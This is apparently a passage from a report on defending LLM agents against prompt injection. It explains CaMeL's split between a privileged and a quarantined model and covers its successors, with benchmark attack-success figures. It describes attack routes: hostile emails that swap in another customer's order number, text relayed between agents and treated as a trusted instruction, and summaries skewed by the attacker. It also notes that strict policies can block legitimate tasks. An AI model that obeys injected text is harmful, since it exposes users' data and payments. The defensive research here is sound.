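Some agents need all three properties and do too much work for a person to check. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed for them. It assumes that a model may follow instructions in injected text and limits what that text can affect.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces CaMeL to two older ideas. One is Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between a privileged model, which plans and acts, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The other is a long-standing security technique that labels data and controls where it may go. CaMeL needs both because an attacker who can't change the agent's plan may still be able to change the data that the plan uses.

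Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to answer the newest email in the delivery queue with the date of the customer's delivery. With CaMeL, the task would run like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, find the order number in it, look up the order, and send the delivery date to the customer.
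2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Here the order number came from an email, and the delivery date came from the database and belongs to a particular customer.
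5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for the mail tool could require that the recipient be someone who may read everything in the message.

A hostile email can't add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. But the email could still contain another customer's order number, and the program would then look up the wrong order. The policy in step 5 would stop the reply, since the sender isn't allowed to read that customer's data.

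The policies are short Python functions, so a company can read and test them like any other software. But they depend on correct labels. If the database has the wrong email address for a customer, the policy will approve a message to the wrong person.

### How well CaMeL works

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure in tests on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it, and removing tools that the task doesn't need. Removing tools is a way of narrowing permissions, but it would do little for the office assistant, which needs its database and mail tools for nearly every task.

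Peters-Gill and colleagues then tested CaMeL in groups of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinating agent. They tested each model on 949 attacked cases per configuration. In multi-CaMeL, their extension of the design, agents keep trusted requests separate from untrusted data when they communicate.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
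|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement in the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show any benefit for that model, although stronger attacks might have succeeded. Zero successful attacks in 949 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

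The team switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. The figures therefore measure the effect of separating requests from data without the check in step 5.

This separation reduces how many tasks agents complete. On 112 tasks from a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

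Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the customer's order turned out to be two parcels with different delivery dates, an ordinary agent could look up the second parcel, but an agent with CaMeL could do so only if its program already allowed for a second parcel. Better models may anticipate more of these cases, which would explain the smaller losses.

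Policy checks can make an agent fail at many more tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. Some attacks succeeded with the checks off. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. A strict policy can easily block legitimate work. For example, a rule against writing to any address that came from an email would stop the office assistant from answering customers.

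### Where CaMeL falls short, and its successors

CaMeL can't help much when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, because the user has then given the document authority over the agent. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment case of this kind, which CaMeL's designers considered out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scoring counted this as an attack. Three other designs had trouble with the same few cases, so Garby and colleagues see these cases as a limit of the whole approach.

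This limit affects the office assistant because it works from customers' emails. If the standing request is to do what each customer asks, the privileged model would need to read the email to write a useful program. The company would instead have to define permitted tasks, such as reporting a delivery date, and pass everything else to staff.

CaMeL also doesn't check whether information is true. An attacker could still influence the quarantined model's summary, and an employee might believe it. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs, so a program with a branch that issues refunds needs a policy for refunds.

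Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness in systems with several agents. An agent may include text from an email in its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as a trusted instruction. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole doesn't keep requests and data apart. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Multi-CaMeL passes untrusted values through a separate channel and blocks any request that contains them.

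Multi-CaMeL is designed for groups in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent, not for agents that share a memory or exchange messages freely. It also uses CaMeL's interpreter, which Garby and colleagues found can leave a value labelled as trusted when it depends on untrusted data.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses the timing of CaMeL's policy checks. CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Some rules also apply to the whole task rather than a single call, such as a rule that every incident ticket must eventually be closed.

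CaMeLoT checks the program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of all the routes that the program could take, and labels each point with the tools called so far and the origin of the data. A model checker, which is software that searches such maps exhaustively, then looks for a route that breaks a rule. A company could write the rule that nobody may receive a refund without approval as:

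**AG**(refund paid ⇒ refund approved)

**A** means "on every route" and **G** means "at every point". If the checker finds a violation, it returns the route that caused it, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. This happens before the program runs, so the company has nothing to undo. The method sometimes rejects safe programs because it assumes a loop could repeat any number of times. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular record, can't be checked until the program runs.

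Garby and colleagues also compared a newer design, RANDORI, which had near-perfect security and completed at least as many tasks as the baseline. If others can repeat this result, CaMeL's drop in completed tasks may come from its particular design rather than from tracking untrusted data in general.

### Limiting the damage when detection fails

The usual argument for limiting what an agent can do is that a hijacking then does little harm, even if a determined attacker can always get past training and filters, as the results for those defenses might suggest. Suppose the office assistant's database account can open 10,000 customers' records, and better filters cut the hijacking rate from 10% to 1%. The expected number of exposed records falls by a factor of ten. If the company instead restricts the account to the sender's own record, a hijacked assistant can expose at most that one record,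 which the sender was probably entitled to see.

Other limits can reduce harms that permissions can't prevent. For a refund agent, a daily maximum on refunds would cap the loss from a successful attack, and a waiting period would give staff time to cancel payments. Sotiropoulos calls such measures blast-radius controls, and his examples include rate limits and separation between agents.

Several layers of defense are stronger than one only if the same attack doesn't defeat them all. Two filters based on similar models may both miss the same malicious email, but a filter and a database permission are less likely to fail together. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues ran, far fewer players solved the last task, which had several layers, than the first, which is some evidence that layers help.

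Sotiropoulos's list also gives no effect sizes for blast-radius controls, signed goals (instructions with a cryptographic proof of who issued them), access tokens tied to one workflow, isolated memory or signed components. Others may have measured some of these. The missing figures matter least for measures the company can test directly, for example by checking that a token stops working when its task ends. They matter more for anomaly monitoring and human approval, which can be in place and still miss most attacks.
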